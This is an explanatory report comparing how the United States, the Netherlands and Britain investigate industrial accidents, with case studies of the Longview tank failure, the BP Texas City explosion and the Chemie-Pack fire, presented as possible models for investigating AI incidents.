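# Who investigates industrial accidents in the United States, the Netherlands and Britain, and the options this gives for AI incidents

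## What does an accident investigator do, and how do the three designs differ?

A safety investigation examines why an accident happened in order to prevent another, not to assign guilt or liability. The practice developed in aviation. In 1926 the United States set up a body to investigate air crashes and publish their causes, and in 1958 Congress firmly separated that work from writing aviation rules, according to the U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History*, a committee report that argued for a similar body for chemical accidents.

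Countries differ in who investigates industrial accidents. The United States has a board that investigates only chemical accidents, while the Netherlands has one board for nearly every sector. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) inspects dangerous plants, enforces the law at them and investigates their accidents. In 2026, several proposals appeared for investigating AI incidents, meaning events in which the development, testing or use of an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it. Each of the three designs is a possible model for these investigations.

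### One explosion, six inquiries

Imagine a chemical plant that stores solvent in a large steel tank. A welder is repairing the walkway on the tank's roof, and vapour is leaking through a patch of rust a few metres away. A spark from the welding ignites the vapour, and the tank explodes, killing two workers.

At least six kinds of inquiry can follow an industrial accident, often examining the same wreckage at the same time. Most of them have a recent example in Longview, Washington, where a tank at the Nippon Dynawave paper mill burst on May 26, 2026. It released about 900,000 gallons of white liquor, a caustic liquid that mills use to break down wood. Eleven workers died.

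The company usually investigates first. Its managers want to know what failed and what they must change before they restart the plant. HSE's *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook for employers, treats this as part of a firm's legal duty to manage safety. But it also notes that a British employer should disclose the circumstances of an accident to injured people who are considering a claim, and that fear of litigation may persuade a firm that it is better not to investigate.

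The regulator's inspectors check whether the company broke the rules and what it must fix. At Longview this took six months. Inspectors interviewed more than 70 witnesses, reviewed more than 40,000 documents, and in November cited the company for 75 violations and fined it about $9.2 million (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, *Nippon Dynawave faces $10 million in state penalties*, 2026). Forty-three of the violations are for the same failure, counted once for each week the mill kept using the tank after a report that its walls were too thin.

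Police and prosecutors investigate whether anyone committed a crime, which affects what people will tell them. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service (2008) points out in its instruction on working alongside the Dutch Safety Board that a suspect in a criminal investigation need not make incriminating statements, whereas a safety investigation depends on everyone involved talking as freely as possible. In Britain, the police lead the investigation after any death at a major chemical site and hand over to the regulator once they or the prosecutors have ruled out unlawful killing. The state attorney general is running the criminal investigation at Longview, according to OPB's *Longview paper mill slapped with $10M in state fines* (2026).

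A civil suit decides whether the company owes the victims money. The mother of two brothers who died at Longview has sued for wrongful death, alleging among other things that the mill failed to maintain its equipment and train its staff (Associated Press, *Records show history of safety complaints*, 2026). Such a case can settle before anyone has established why the tank failed.

If the explosion shakes public confidence badly enough, a British minister can also set up a public inquiry. The Institute for Government's *How government inquiries succeed* (2025) calls this decision political. The UK government had 19 public inquiries under way in December 2025. Their role is awkward because it combines preventing accidents with examining blame. The barrister Jason Beer, cited by the Institute for Government, lists who was responsible among the questions an inquiry asks, along with what happened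 and why. Yet according to the official notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005*, an inquiry has no power to determine civil or criminal liability, though the public often feels strongly that it should.

In the remaining investigation, the safety investigation, investigators try to find out why the tank exploded and how to prevent another explosion, quite possibly at another company. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which cannot fine anyone, is responsible for this investigation at Longview. Its full report should come out in spring 2027.

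Safety investigators also study near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. HSE considers these much easier to investigate, because nobody has been injured and there is no threat of a lawsuit. For example, a worker who turned the wrong valve is more likely to admit it, and to explain that the valves all look the same, if no colleague was scalded.

### Immediate and underlying causes

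The immediate cause of the imagined explosion is a spark igniting solvent vapour. An investigator who stopped there could recommend little more than careful welding.

Underlying causes are the failures of management, design, staffing or oversight that allowed the immediate failure to happen. Suppose nobody tested the air on the roof that morning because the supervisor responsible was covering three jobs after a round of cuts, and the company had twice postponed a roof inspection that would have found the rust. Fixing either problem would also protect people from accidents that don't involve welders. HSE pictures the sequence as a row of dominoes and calls the failures furthest from the accident "root causes". Removing the domino next to the accident stops only that sequence, while removing the first may prevent a whole series of accidents. For the same reason, the workbook says it is "rarely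 acceptable" to conclude that operator error was the sole cause.

The U.S. Senate committee wanted the chemical board to work on an "all cause" theory, in which investigators look for every circumstance that contributed to an accident and that somebody could change, rather than for one decisive cause.

The Longview accident shows how far back an investigation can lead. It is fairly clear that the immediate cause was the pressure of the liquid exceeding the strength of the corroded walls. CSB's *Fatal Tank Failure at Nippon Dynawave Packaging Company* (2026), an interim update from August, reports that an inspection contractor measured the walls in July 2025 and told the mill that the tank was not fit for continued service without repairs. The contractor came back in October and again in February and found large areas still below the minimum safe thickness, but the mill kept running the tank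 normally.

The tank burst because its walls were thin, and so many people were in the way because of where it stood and when it failed. It stood in a courtyard, with nothing around it to contain a spill, among buildings whose ground floors held workshops, break rooms and locker rooms. Maintenance crews met there shortly after 7:00 each morning, and the tank failed at about 7:09. An engineer who had worked on its installation for the mill's previous owner told the board that the company put it in the courtyard because "that was the available area".

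### Why the regulator may be part of the story

If the regulator in the imagined explosion had agreed to both postponements of the roof inspection, its decision would be one of the underlying causes. An investigator allowed to examine only the company would miss it.

A similar question remains open at Longview. Four days after the accident, Ford (2026) reported in *WA agencies lacked role inspecting failed chemical tank in Longview mill disaster* that no state agency was responsible for inspecting the tank. The Department of Ecology inspects underground tanks at least every three years because leaks threaten groundwater, but its permits for the mill did not cover the soundness of above-ground tanks. The Department of Labor & Industries could check that the company was assessing its hazards, but it did not inspect storage tanks. A state inspection might not have saved anyone, since the mill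 already had the measurements and an inspector would have added little new information. But an inspector would have had the power to compel repairs, which may have been what was missing. The CSB has listed regulatory requirements for paper mills among the topics it will examine.

A regulator is badly placed to investigate its own part in an accident, since it cannot cite itself for a violation. The U.S. Senate committee argued in 1989 that an agency that both makes rules and investigates accidents is unlikely to admit quickly that its rules were inadequate. The committee also argued that such an agency tends to look for violations and nearly ignore causes on which it can take no enforcement action.

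Longview only partly supports the senators, who were arguing for a new board. The state's inspectors examined emails and internal documents as well as the broken steel, and built most of their case on what managers knew and failed to do. But the causes they pursued were also offences. The 75 violations that the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries describes concern the weeks of continued operation, poor inspection and follow-up at 14 tanks, and emergency planning. None concerns the decision to put a tank of caustic liquid beside the locker rooms.

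### The three designs

The American design is a stand-alone sectoral board, a permanent body that investigates accidents in one industry and neither regulates nor prosecutes. Congress passed the law establishing the CSB in 1990, and the board began work in 1998. It works mainly by publishing recommendations, which are non-binding requests for a named company, regulator or other body to take a specific action. Congress kept the board separate from the two federal agencies that regulate chemical plants, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. The CSB says this was so that its investigators could review the regulations and how well the agencies enforce them.

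The Dutch Safety Board, which dates from 2005, is a multi-sector board, meaning a permanent investigator that covers many industries and public services under one law. It must investigate certain accidents in aviation, shipping, rail and the chemical industry, and it chooses its other subjects itself. For example, it produced three reports on the government's handling of the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the Institute for Government's *The Dutch Safety Board*. Like the CSB, it makes recommendations and leaves others to decide who is to blame. Before it existed, the Dutch government set up temporary committees to investigate disasters outside transport and defence, such as the firework explosion in Enschede.

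Britain uses regulator-led investigation, in which the authority that sets or enforces the rules at a site also investigates its accidents. At major-hazard sites, which hold enough dangerous material to fall under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations, the investigator is the COMAH Competent Authority. In England, this is chiefly HSE and the Environment Agency acting jointly, according to the government's policy paper *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences*.

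The authority assesses a site's safety plans, inspects the site, investigates its accidents and takes enforcement action. According to HSE's *Understanding COMAH*, a guide for the companies that run these sites, an investigation aims to find the immediate and underlying causes, secure remedies and determine whether anyone broke the law. Investigators are to trace technical faults back to the company's safety management and leadership, but the guide describes no search for causes beyond the company. After the imagined explosion, the investigators would work for the same authority that had agreed to postpone the roof inspection.

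### Four tests, and how they pull against each other

Independence concerns who can steer or silence the investigator, such as a minister who can withhold its report or a regulator who can edit the chapter about itself. Breadth covers which kinds of accident the investigator may look into and how far up the chain of responsibility it may go. Expertise is whether the investigator can understand what it finds. For example, someone on the team has to be able to read a corrosion survey and notice what is missing from it. Influence is whether anyone acts on the findings.

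No design can maximize all four. Breadth and expertise, for example, trade off against each other. The Dutch Safety Board says it may investigate nearly any area of life, and that about two-thirds of its bureau of roughly eighty people are investigators. That leaves a little over fifty investigators to cover aircraft, ships, trains, refineries and everything else. The CSB's staff are chemical and mechanical engineers and other specialists, many with years in the industry, so they would already be familiar with equipment such as a solvent tank when an investigation began. But the CSB covers fewer kinds of accident. Under the Senate committee's plan, the National Transportation Safety Board would take the lead if the same solvent exploded in a railway tank car.

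The Dutch board can get the expertise it lacks from associate members who know particular sectors and from specialists borrowed for a single case. The Public Prosecution Service mentions inspectorates and companies, such as Shell, as sources of these specialists. The board stays in charge of the investigation, but it may rely on someone whose employer runs refineries to explain a refinery, which would make the investigation less independent.

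Independence and influence conflict more directly. If a British inspector learns from an explosion that a tank roof needs more frequent checks, the inspector's own authority has a legal duty to see that the operator makes the necessary changes, under the regulation headed *Action to be taken following a major accident*. A separate board can only recommend changes. The U.S. Senate committee knew this and tried to make use of it by having the board prod a reluctant Environmental Protection Agency into writing rules. It required the agency to answer every recommendation formally and in public, though not to agree, and it barred other federal officials from altering the board's reports before release. Similarly, the CSB could conclude next spring that Washington State should have been inspecting tanks like the one at Longview, but it would then have to persuade the state to start inspecting them.

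## How does the US Chemical Safety Board work?

The CSB can require a company to show it almost anything about an accident, but cannot order it to make changes. Its mandate comes from section 112(r)(6) of the Clean Air Act, which the CSB's *Legislative Authority* reprints in full.

### What the board must investigate and what it can demand

The law requires the board to investigate any accidental release that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage, and to publish the cause or probable cause. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines an accidental release as an unexpected emission of a dangerous substance into the air from a fixed site. This includes the air inside the site, so a gas leak that never leaves the building can qualify.

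The board may also study a hazard without waiting for a particular accident. In 2002 it reviewed more than 150 serious incidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions, and it says the review led it to recommend new federal rules.

After a serious chemical release, the board's investigators may enter the site, inspect its equipment and records, and take samples. They may also subpoena witnesses and documents and require written answers from the company. After a release in 2015, a company argued that the board could demand information only about the cause of that release, and a district judge refused to enforce some of the subpoenas. A federal appeals court then upheld the board's authority to ask about potential releases as well, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *CSB's Subpoena Power Extends to Potential Chemical Releases*. The board can therefore investigate releases that nearly happened,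 which would often have been worse than the actual one.

The board cannot fine or prosecute companies, set safety rules for plants or shut plants down. Victims cannot use its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Secretary of Labor, who is responsible for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), must reply in writing within 180 days to any recommendation the board sends them, and give reasons if they refuse it. The law sets no such deadline for companies to reply.

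The board can publicly name companies that do not act on its recommendations. In October 2026 it announced that Yenkin-Majestic, a manufacturer that had a deadly explosion at its plant in Columbus, Ohio, had failed to implement them, according to CSB's *Media Room*.

### From the first report to the vote

An investigation usually starts with a notification. The law requires companies to promptly tell the board about any release it has the authority to investigate. The board can refer violations of this requirement to the EPA, which is one of the few ways its work leads directly to enforcement. Congress asked for the reporting rule in 1990, but the board issued it only after a federal court ordered it to in 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Chemical Safety Board Quietly Expands Its Incidents Review*.

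The board needs accident reports quickly because it must decide whether to send investigators before the wreckage is cleared. Companies also report some releases to the EPA, but they have up to six months to do so. CSB's *ARR Supporting Statement A* (2024) describes this as long after the board must decide.

The chairperson consults the other members, then decides whether to open an investigation and send a team. Under the CSB's *Board Order 028* (2026), the members can vote to recall the investigators and cancel the investigation.

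The board received 609 reports between March 2020 and February 2026, 92 of them involving deaths, according to Safety+Health's *'Safety can't depend on a badge color'*. That is about 15 fatal accidents a year, and the board selects only several accidents a year for a full investigation. It has long investigated fewer accidents than the law requires. In fiscal 2007 the board learned of 35 fatal accidents and investigated one, according to Chemistry World's *US panel allegedly investigated only one of 35 lethal accidents last year*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the board was investigating far fewer accidents than the law required.

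Since January 2025 the board has partly filled this gap with short summaries of accidents that it has not fully investigated. It had published 94 by February 2026, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Volume 4 of Incident Reports* (2026). The summaries rely on information that companies submit under the reporting rule, so they are less independent than a full investigation, but they can still reveal patterns. The February volume describes two accidents in 2025 in which workers took apart the wrong equipment, and the board connected them to a leak that killed two people at a Texas refinery in 2024.

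CSB's *Board Order 040* (2017) puts one investigator in charge of the team for a full investigation. The investigators photograph the site, secure physical evidence and arrange laboratory tests. They begin with voluntary interviews and requests for documents, and use subpoenas if people refuse. If the workers have a union, the lead investigator must involve it in activities such as walking through the site and reviewing drafts.

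The team then checks whether the company followed the relevant laws and industry standards, and whether those laws and standards were good enough. Because of this second question, an investigation can also examine the regulator. Investigators organize the causes in a diagram such as a logic tree, which starts with the accident and branches backwards into the conditions that produced it. For the imagined solvent tank, one branch would lead from the vapour to the rust and then to the postponed roof inspection, and another from the spark to the missing air test.

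The team sends its draft report out for internal and external review. If the investigators cannot agree on an important point, the executive director summarizes the opposing views for the board and proposes a resolution. Board members can amend the report, and then they vote on it in writing or at a public meeting. According to the CSB, the published report does not name individuals.

The board approves reports by simple majority. After it shrank to two members in July 2025, both members had to agree, because a tied vote means no action. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) warned in May that a single remaining member could not approve reports, but the board changed that rule in June. The board says the whole process generally takes six to eighteen months.

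### How the Texas City tower overflowed

The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on March 23, 2005, killed 15 people and injured 180. That was the highest death toll of any accident the board had investigated until October 2025, when 16 workers died at an explosives plant in Tennessee.

CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs what happened when workers restarted part of a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for gasoline, after a month of maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out, because an operator had closed the outlet valve. The level gauge covered only a five-foot band near the bottom of the tower, and it showed the level falling while the tower was filling. A separate high-level alarm never went off.

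The liquid reached the top of the tower and ran into a pipe down its side. The pressure there rose until three relief valves opened, sending the liquid into a blowdown drum, a vessel that catches emergency discharges. The drum was too small, and its old design vented into the open air through a tall stack instead of to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling diesel pickup truck probably ignited. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or around temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet from the drum.

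### Why it overflowed

BP's own investigation, finished in December 2005, emphasized that staff had not followed established procedures, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). That was true, but the CSB wanted to know why the staff had not followed them.

The board's investigators arrived the morning after the explosion, conducted 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the operators were probably exhausted after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The control screen did not clearly show that far more liquid was entering the tower than leaving it. BP had not assigned a second person to the control board, although a staffing study had recommended one for every startup of the unit. The written procedures were out of date, and high liquid levels had occurred in most earlier startups, so departing from the procedures had come to seem normal.

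The investigators then traced these problems up through BP's management. BP had cut the central training staff from 28 people to 8. Its executives had sought budget cuts of 25 percent in 1999 and another 25 percent in 2005, although much of the refinery's equipment was in disrepair. In 2002 engineers proposed connecting the blowdown drum to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option.

Managers could also take reassurance from the refinery's rate of recorded injuries, which was a third of the industry average. But most such injuries come from accidents like slips and falls, which reveal very little about whether a tower is likely to overflow. The board concluded that BP had rewarded improvements in personal safety while neglecting process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases.

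The evidence for these underlying causes is less direct than the evidence for the closed valve, because nobody can test whether a larger training department would have prevented the disaster. The board was fairly careful about this, and wrote that the disaster would have been "less likely to occur" if BP had reviewed the safety effects of its reorganizations and cuts. But the case for looking beyond the operators is strong, because replacing everyone on shift that day would not have fixed the faulty instruments, replaced the open stack or moved the trailers.

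### What the board found about OSHA

OSHA had many opportunities to notice the danger. At least ten people had died in accidents at the refinery in the previous 20 years, including three in 2004. In that time OSHA proposed penalties of $270,255 and collected $77,860. It carried out only one planned inspection of the refinery's process safety, in 1998. Its other visits followed events such as accidents and complaints.

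In 1992 OSHA cited a similar blowdown drum at the refinery as unsafe. Amoco, which owned the refinery at the time, argued that the design met industry standards, and OSHA withdrew the citation as part of a settlement.

The CSB traced this record to national policy. OSHA chose which workplaces to inspect largely by their injury rates, the same measure that had misled BP. OSHA's instructions also called for planned, comprehensive inspections of plants at risk of a catastrophe, but federal inspectors carried out none at oil refineries between 1995 and March 2005. In 1990, after an explosion at another Texas plant killed 23 people, OSHA had promised to change its priorities.

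The board compared this with Britain, where HSE sent a team of specialists to each of the country's nine refineries every year for planned inspections lasting 80 to 150 days. The board is separate from any regulator, but the model it held up, HSE, both regulates sites and investigates accidents at them.

The board also met some resistance in this part of the investigation. It asked OSHA how many process-safety inspectors it had and how they were trained, but had not received the information when it published its report. It could still make its case because OSHA's inspection records were public. If a regulator kept such records secret, an investigator might have much less evidence.

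### What BP, the industry and OSHA did next

The refinery had a major fire in July 2005 and another serious accident on August 10. The Chemical Safety Board could not order BP to stop operating. On August 17, it issued an urgent recommendation asking BP's directors to commission an independent panel on safety management and culture at the company's American refineries. BP agreed and appointed James Baker, a former Secretary of State, to chair the panel.

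The CSB may enter a site only after a serious release there, so it could not normally have inspected BP's four other American refineries. The Baker panel got around this limit by examining all five refineries, and in January 2007 it reported significant process-safety problems at every one. The board, not the panel, investigated the causes of the explosion.

In October 2005 the board also urged the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association that writes technical standards for the oil industry, to keep occupied trailers away from hazardous areas. It could do this before it had a full account of BP's management because the danger of working in trailers beside a blowdown drum was already clear. The institute produced a new standard that bans lightweight wooden trailers from such areas, and the board marked the recommendation as completed in March 2008.

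The full account took almost exactly two years. The five members approved it unanimously on March 20, 2007, at a public meeting in Texas City attended by more than 200 people, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes "Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels"* (2007).

OSHA moved much faster. By September 2005 it had settled with BP over 301 violations, with a fine of about $21 million, then the largest in OSHA's history. The settlement also required BP to fix the violations and hire an outside expert to audit the refinery. But OSHA did not comprehensively inspect any of the refinery's other 29 process units.

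The board made 26 recommendations to nine organizations. By March 2025 it considered 25 of them successfully closed, according to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. BP appointed several directors to oversee process safety and began tracking warning signs such as gas releases and overdue inspections. The American Petroleum Institute wrote standards for measuring process safety and limiting working hours. The board did not close its fatigue recommendation to the institute until January 2021, nearly 14 years after making it.

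OSHA satisfied the board's request for a national inspection programme focused on blowdown drums at refineries, and the board accepted an alternative to its proposal for stronger planned inspections. But in 2025 OSHA had still not changed its rules to make companies review the safety effects of mergers, staff reductions and budget cuts. This is the only one of the three recommendations still open, and it concerns one of the deepest causes the board found, since the board had linked such decisions to the explosion. The board classes OSHA's response as unacceptable but can do little more than keep asking.

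A closed recommendation means that the recipient did something the board found acceptable, but not necessarily that accidents became rarer. In 2022 a fatal fire broke out at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, one of the five refineries the Baker panel had examined. The board again recommended that refineries guard against overflows, and OSHA proposed more than $156,000 in penalties against BP, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* (2025).

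## How does the Dutch Safety Board work?

The Dutch Safety Board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid) can investigate almost any accident in the Netherlands and must by law investigate some. Before it opened in 2005, the country had a permanent board for transport accidents and a temporary committee for military accidents.

### Why the Netherlands created one board

After other disasters, the inspectorate that supervised the activity carried out a one-off inquiry. Maatschappij en Veiligheid's *Het onafhankelijk onderzoek in de EU* (2016), a paper on independent investigation in Europe, explains that the inspectorates had the necessary knowledge, experience and legal powers. The public accepted these inquiries for a long time because people thought of government and safety as much the same thing. But an inspectorate could end up investigating a disaster caused by a danger it had overlooked.

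The Dutch Safety Board was created partly in response to two disasters, according to *Evaluatie Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid* (Schelfhout, de Craen and colleagues, 2024), the latest legally required evaluation of the board. In May 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in a residential part of Enschede, and in the first hour of 2001 a deadly fire broke out in a crowded café in Volendam. Parliament wanted a permanent, independent investigator with a broad outlook and a mandate strong enough that the government would not need a new committee for every disaster.

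A committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, unanimously welcomed the idea of a single independent board. Some members expected the board to start work in January 2004, but the act did not become law until December of that year.

The new board absorbed the Transport Safety Board, which dated from 1999, and a temporary committee on defence accidents from 2003, according to the Staatscourant (2007), a government gazette. It took over the transport board's staff and unfinished cases, so it started with experienced investigators, although their experience was in transport, not chemical plants.

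Parliament also tried to reduce overlapping inquiries. Under a companion law in the Staatsblad (2004), the official record of Dutch legislation, the police, fire-service and disaster laws no longer require an investigation if the board is investigating the same event. But other bodies may still investigate, and several did after the fire at Moerdijk in 2011.

### What it must investigate and what it may

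The act that governs the board, Staatsblad's *Rijkswet Onderzoeksraad voor veiligheid* (2004), gives it the sole purpose of preventing future accidents or limiting their consequences. The board may investigate any event that causes death, injury, or damage to property or the environment, or that creates a danger of these, so it can also investigate near misses. The main exclusions are riots and other disturbances of public order, police action to maintain order, and military action in wartime.

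A government decree lists the aviation, shipping, rail and industrial events that the board must investigate, but the board can decide how deeply to examine them. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Annual report 2025* (2026), 139 of the 156 investigations it completed in 2025 concerned aviation and shipping incidents that it "did not extensively investigate", usually because the cause was clear and there was little more to learn.

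Such a case took an average of 12 to 26 hours in the years that Schelfhout and colleagues studied, while a large investigation took thousands of hours. The board publishes the brief cases in periodic collections, much like the CSB's short summaries.

Industry makes up a small part of the board's work. Of the 530 reports of accidents and near misses it received in 2025, 254 came from shipping, 247 from aviation, 28 from rail and one from industry. The board completed three industrial investigations and started two.

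Outside the compulsory cases, the board chooses whether to investigate. It normally has to decide within five days of an accident, although the chair can start a provisional investigation sooner. A minister, a mayor or the head of a province may request an investigation in writing. The board must answer within four weeks, a deadline it can extend once, and must give reasons if it refuses.

The board makes these choices using a framework with five headings: legal mandate, safety, society, administrative context and feasibility. An important factor is whether an investigation could make people safer. The board also considers how serious the event was, how many people it affected and whether another body is already investigating. If an inspectorate is examining the same factory fire, for example, the board asks what its own investigation could add.

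The framework has improved at least one part of the process by making board members check whether enough investigators are available. Previously, members could launch several large investigations at a single meeting without properly consulting the staff who would carry them out. It is less clear whether the framework changes which cases the board selects. Some of the people Schelfhout and colleagues interviewed doubted this, since members must still judge whether, for example, strong public concern outweighs a modest chance of learning something new. The framework is also not public, and outsiders said they could not always tell why the board had investigated one case and not another.

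The board now interprets its remit more broadly than it once did. In a 2009 letter, it said that it could act only in response to events and could not analyse gaps in safety policy in general. But the act also lets it investigate whole categories of events. Between 2021 and 2023 it investigated how well the Netherlands protected people living near the Tata Steel works and two other plants from long-term emissions. An investigator that waited for a single accident might never have examined harm that builds up so slowly.

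### Entry, evidence and penalties

The board's investigators may enter any place with their equipment, except that they need the resident's consent to enter a home that isn't on a ship. They may call on the police to get them in. They may demand information, copy business records, and take objects and samples away for testing. Everyone must cooperate within a reasonable time, though people whose profession binds them to secrecy may refuse.

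The Dutch act lets investigators use these powers wherever their task reasonably requires it, so they could probably visit a company's other plants to check for the same problem. The CSB, by contrast, could not normally have inspected BP's other refineries after the Texas City explosion.

Refusing to cooperate with the board is a crime. The maximum penalty is three months in prison or a fine of €4,100, according to the Institute for Government. The fine would matter very little to a refinery company, but the threat of prison might matter more to the manager who has the records. People also have a reason to talk willingly, because the law generally prevents courts from using their statements to the board as evidence.

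### From the first visit to publication

Investigators are on call 24 hours a day. After a serious accident they visit the site, make initial inquiries and coordinate their work with others there, such as the emergency services. The mayor can order that nobody disturb the scene. If the law does not require an investigation, the board uses what the investigators find to decide whether to continue.

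The investigators then collect documents, examine physical evidence and interview people in private. They send each person a written account of their interview. The 2004 act also allows public hearings with witnesses under oath. But the board must hear a witness in private if the witness requests it and believes that testifying in public could expose them or a close relative to punishment or a damaging civil judgment.

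Next, the team works out the causes, relying heavily on established methods such as AcciMap, a diagram that arranges causes in layers from the equipment up to the government. For the imagined solvent tank, the rust would be near the bottom, the company's staff cuts in the middle and the regulator's agreement to postpone an inspection near the top.

Several people check the work as it proceeds. The project leader, a research manager and one board member usually meet every two weeks, and each team has a secretary whose role includes challenging the team's reasoning. For larger or more specialized cases, the board often sets up an advisory committee of outside experts. The board's leaflet *Increasing safety through investigation* describes the committee as a way of monitoring quality. The committee gives advice at various stages, but the board remains responsible for the report.

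The board then sends a draft to the people, companies and authorities whose actions or failures seem to have contributed to the accident. They have four weeks to comment and must keep the draft secret. The board may leave its recommendations out of the draft. If it rejects a comment, it must explain why in the final report. Commenting lets a company or ministry correct mistakes. It may also press for gentler wording, but the published explanations make such pressure easier to see.

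Some recipients told Schelfhout and colleagues that the board's drafts often arrived without warning, so they had to find staff and expertise in a hurry. One organization waited anxiously until publication day for the board's verdict, unaware that the investigation did not cover its role.

The board decides when to publish the final report, which does not name the people involved. If the board discovers a danger that needs immediate action, it must issue recommendations before the investigation ends.

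### Why investigations often take more than a year

Under the act, the board should aim to publish within twelve months of an accident, but it often misses this target. In 2023, large investigations took 534 days on average, shorter investigations of compulsory cases took 645, and the brief aviation and shipping cases took 217.

The shorter investigations took longer on average than the large ones, probably in part because the board was clearing a backlog. It finished 14 of the shorter investigations in 2023, compared with four in 2019, and completing old cases raises the average.

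The Dutch Safety Board's *Jaarverslag 2021* (2023), an annual report, attributes the long investigations to meticulous checking, because the board's reports must leave no doubt about the facts. This justifies some of the delay, but in an internal note from 2023, the board's own staff concluded that its internal processes were the main problem. Employees treated deadlines as fairly optional, underestimated how much work a case needed and lost time putting teams together. Waiting for information from others and meeting international obligations added to the delays.

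For example, an aircraft dropped pieces of its engine on the town of Meerssen in February 2021, and the board published its report in April 2023. The board had many aviation cases at the time, and the team changed because one member had too much work. An investigator also told Schelfhout and colleagues that a narrower focus could have made the investigation faster.

In 2022 the board started a project to shorten its investigations. The proposals included choosing the depth of an investigation and its team sooner, discussing time along with scope, and monitoring progress more closely. The board saw a slight improvement at first. The share of investigations it finished within a year also rose from 51 percent in 2019 to 84 percent in 2023, but much of this increase came from dealing with more incidents briefly.

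According to its annual report for 2025, the board finished 16 more investigations than it started, leaving 101 open at the end of the year. The report does not include how long investigations took, so readers cannot tell from it whether large ones have become faster.

### The fire at Chemie-Pack

Chemie-Pack was a company with about fifty employees on an industrial estate at Moerdijk, in the south of the Netherlands. It mixed and packaged chemicals but did not make them. The board's report, *Brand bij Chemie-Pack te Moerdijk* (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid, 2012), describes how an attempt to thaw a frozen pump started a fire that destroyed the company.

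On the afternoon of January 5, 2011, workers were pumping resin out of a plastic container in the yard when the silencer on the pump's exhaust froze in the cold. After talking to a supervisor, a worker thawed it with a gas burner. Workers had done this before, because the silencer froze every winter, but thawing it this way violated the company's rules and its permit. They were also not supposed to pump liquids in the yard, because it had no means of containing a leak or a fire.

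The fire started at the pump and spread quickly. About 250 plastic containers and more than 50 steel drums stood in the yard, more than the company should have kept there. The containers melted and their contents caught fire. These contents included xylene, a flammable solvent, and 2-EHN, a diesel additive that ignites by itself at 130°C and can explode when it gets hot. The flames soon reached the storage halls.

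The fire also destroyed a neighbouring company, badly polluted the surrounding area and sent a large plume of smoke towards Dordrecht. Nobody died or was injured, but local health services received 545 reports of health complaints over the following days. The government initially estimated its own costs at €37 million, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer.

The law required the board to investigate even though there were no casualties. It examined the causes of the fire and the authorities' communication with the public, which had visibly gone wrong during the fire. Annie Brouwer-Korf, a board member, chaired an advisory committee of twelve. Another board member, Erwin Muller, took no part in the case because he also directed an institute for safety and crisis management.

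### What the board found about the permit and the inspections

The board was especially critical of Chemie-Pack, but also wanted to know how the company had been able to work this way for so long. Chemie-Pack was one of just over 400 companies that had to follow the Dutch version of the European rules on major accidents. These rules make each company responsible for identifying and controlling its hazards, while the authorities check that it does.

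The municipality of Moerdijk issued the company's environmental permit. In 2003 it noticed that the site had changed so much that the old permit no longer fitted, and asked for a new application by October 1. The company stalled, requested extensions and sent incomplete information. The municipality tolerated this and did not grant the permit until January 2009. The board judged the municipality slow and too lenient. It also questioned whether officials had checked that the company's documents were correct, according to *Eindconclusies brand Chemie-Pack gelekt*, a trade-press article about a leaked copy of the report.

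A regional environmental service, the national Labour Inspectorate and the regional fire service inspected the site together and found many violations over the years. The company usually fixed them after some urging, but often without dealing with the underlying causes. For a long time the inspectors did not treat the pattern as a sign of poor safety management. Between 2002 and 2010 the municipality issued nine orders threatening the company with fines, but collected only €13,000.

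The inspectors also announced every visit in advance and rescheduled if the date was inconvenient. This gave Chemie-Pack the chance to stop any work its permit did not allow before they arrived. The board concluded that supervision must include unannounced visits, to check whether a company follows its safety policy in practice.

The slow follow-up was probably a more serious weakness than the announced visits. On an inspection in March 2010, the team noticed a large gap between the company's documents and what happened on the site, and called its safety plans a "paper tiger". It then scheduled the next inspection for about a year later, in the spring of 2011. The fire broke out in January 2011. An unannounced visit might have revealed the problem earlier, but the inspectors already knew enough to act in March 2010.

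### What the board added to the other inquiries

The fire led to the kind of overlapping inquiries that Parliament had hoped to avoid. Three national inspectorates investigated, as did local and regional bodies, and prosecutors opened a criminal case. The board noted that people were asking how these inquiries fitted together, and recalled that it had been set up because of the wish for someone to direct such work.

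Some of the inspectorates were much faster than the board. The environmental inspectorate produced *Chemie-Pack Moerdijk* (2011), a 68-page report on the company's permits and supervision, on March 4, two months after the fire. The minister had told the Tweede Kamer to expect the board's report in December 2011, but it appeared on February 9, 2012, thirteen months after the fire. The board relied partly on the environmental inspectorate's work for its account of the permit and the inspections.

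The inspectorates were also willing to criticize other authorities. The Public Order and Safety Inspectorate held the company entirely responsible for the fire, but found that the municipality and the regional safety authority had prepared poorly for serious risks, according to the press release *Persbericht minister Opstelten*.

The board's independence made more difference when it examined the inspectorates. Within two months of the fire, the environmental inspectorate announced that safety was inadequate at many other high-risk companies. The board was surprised that the inspectorate could establish this so quickly when nobody had known it before. An inspectorate would have found it awkward to ask why its own work had not revealed the problem earlier.

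### What changed in Dutch supervision

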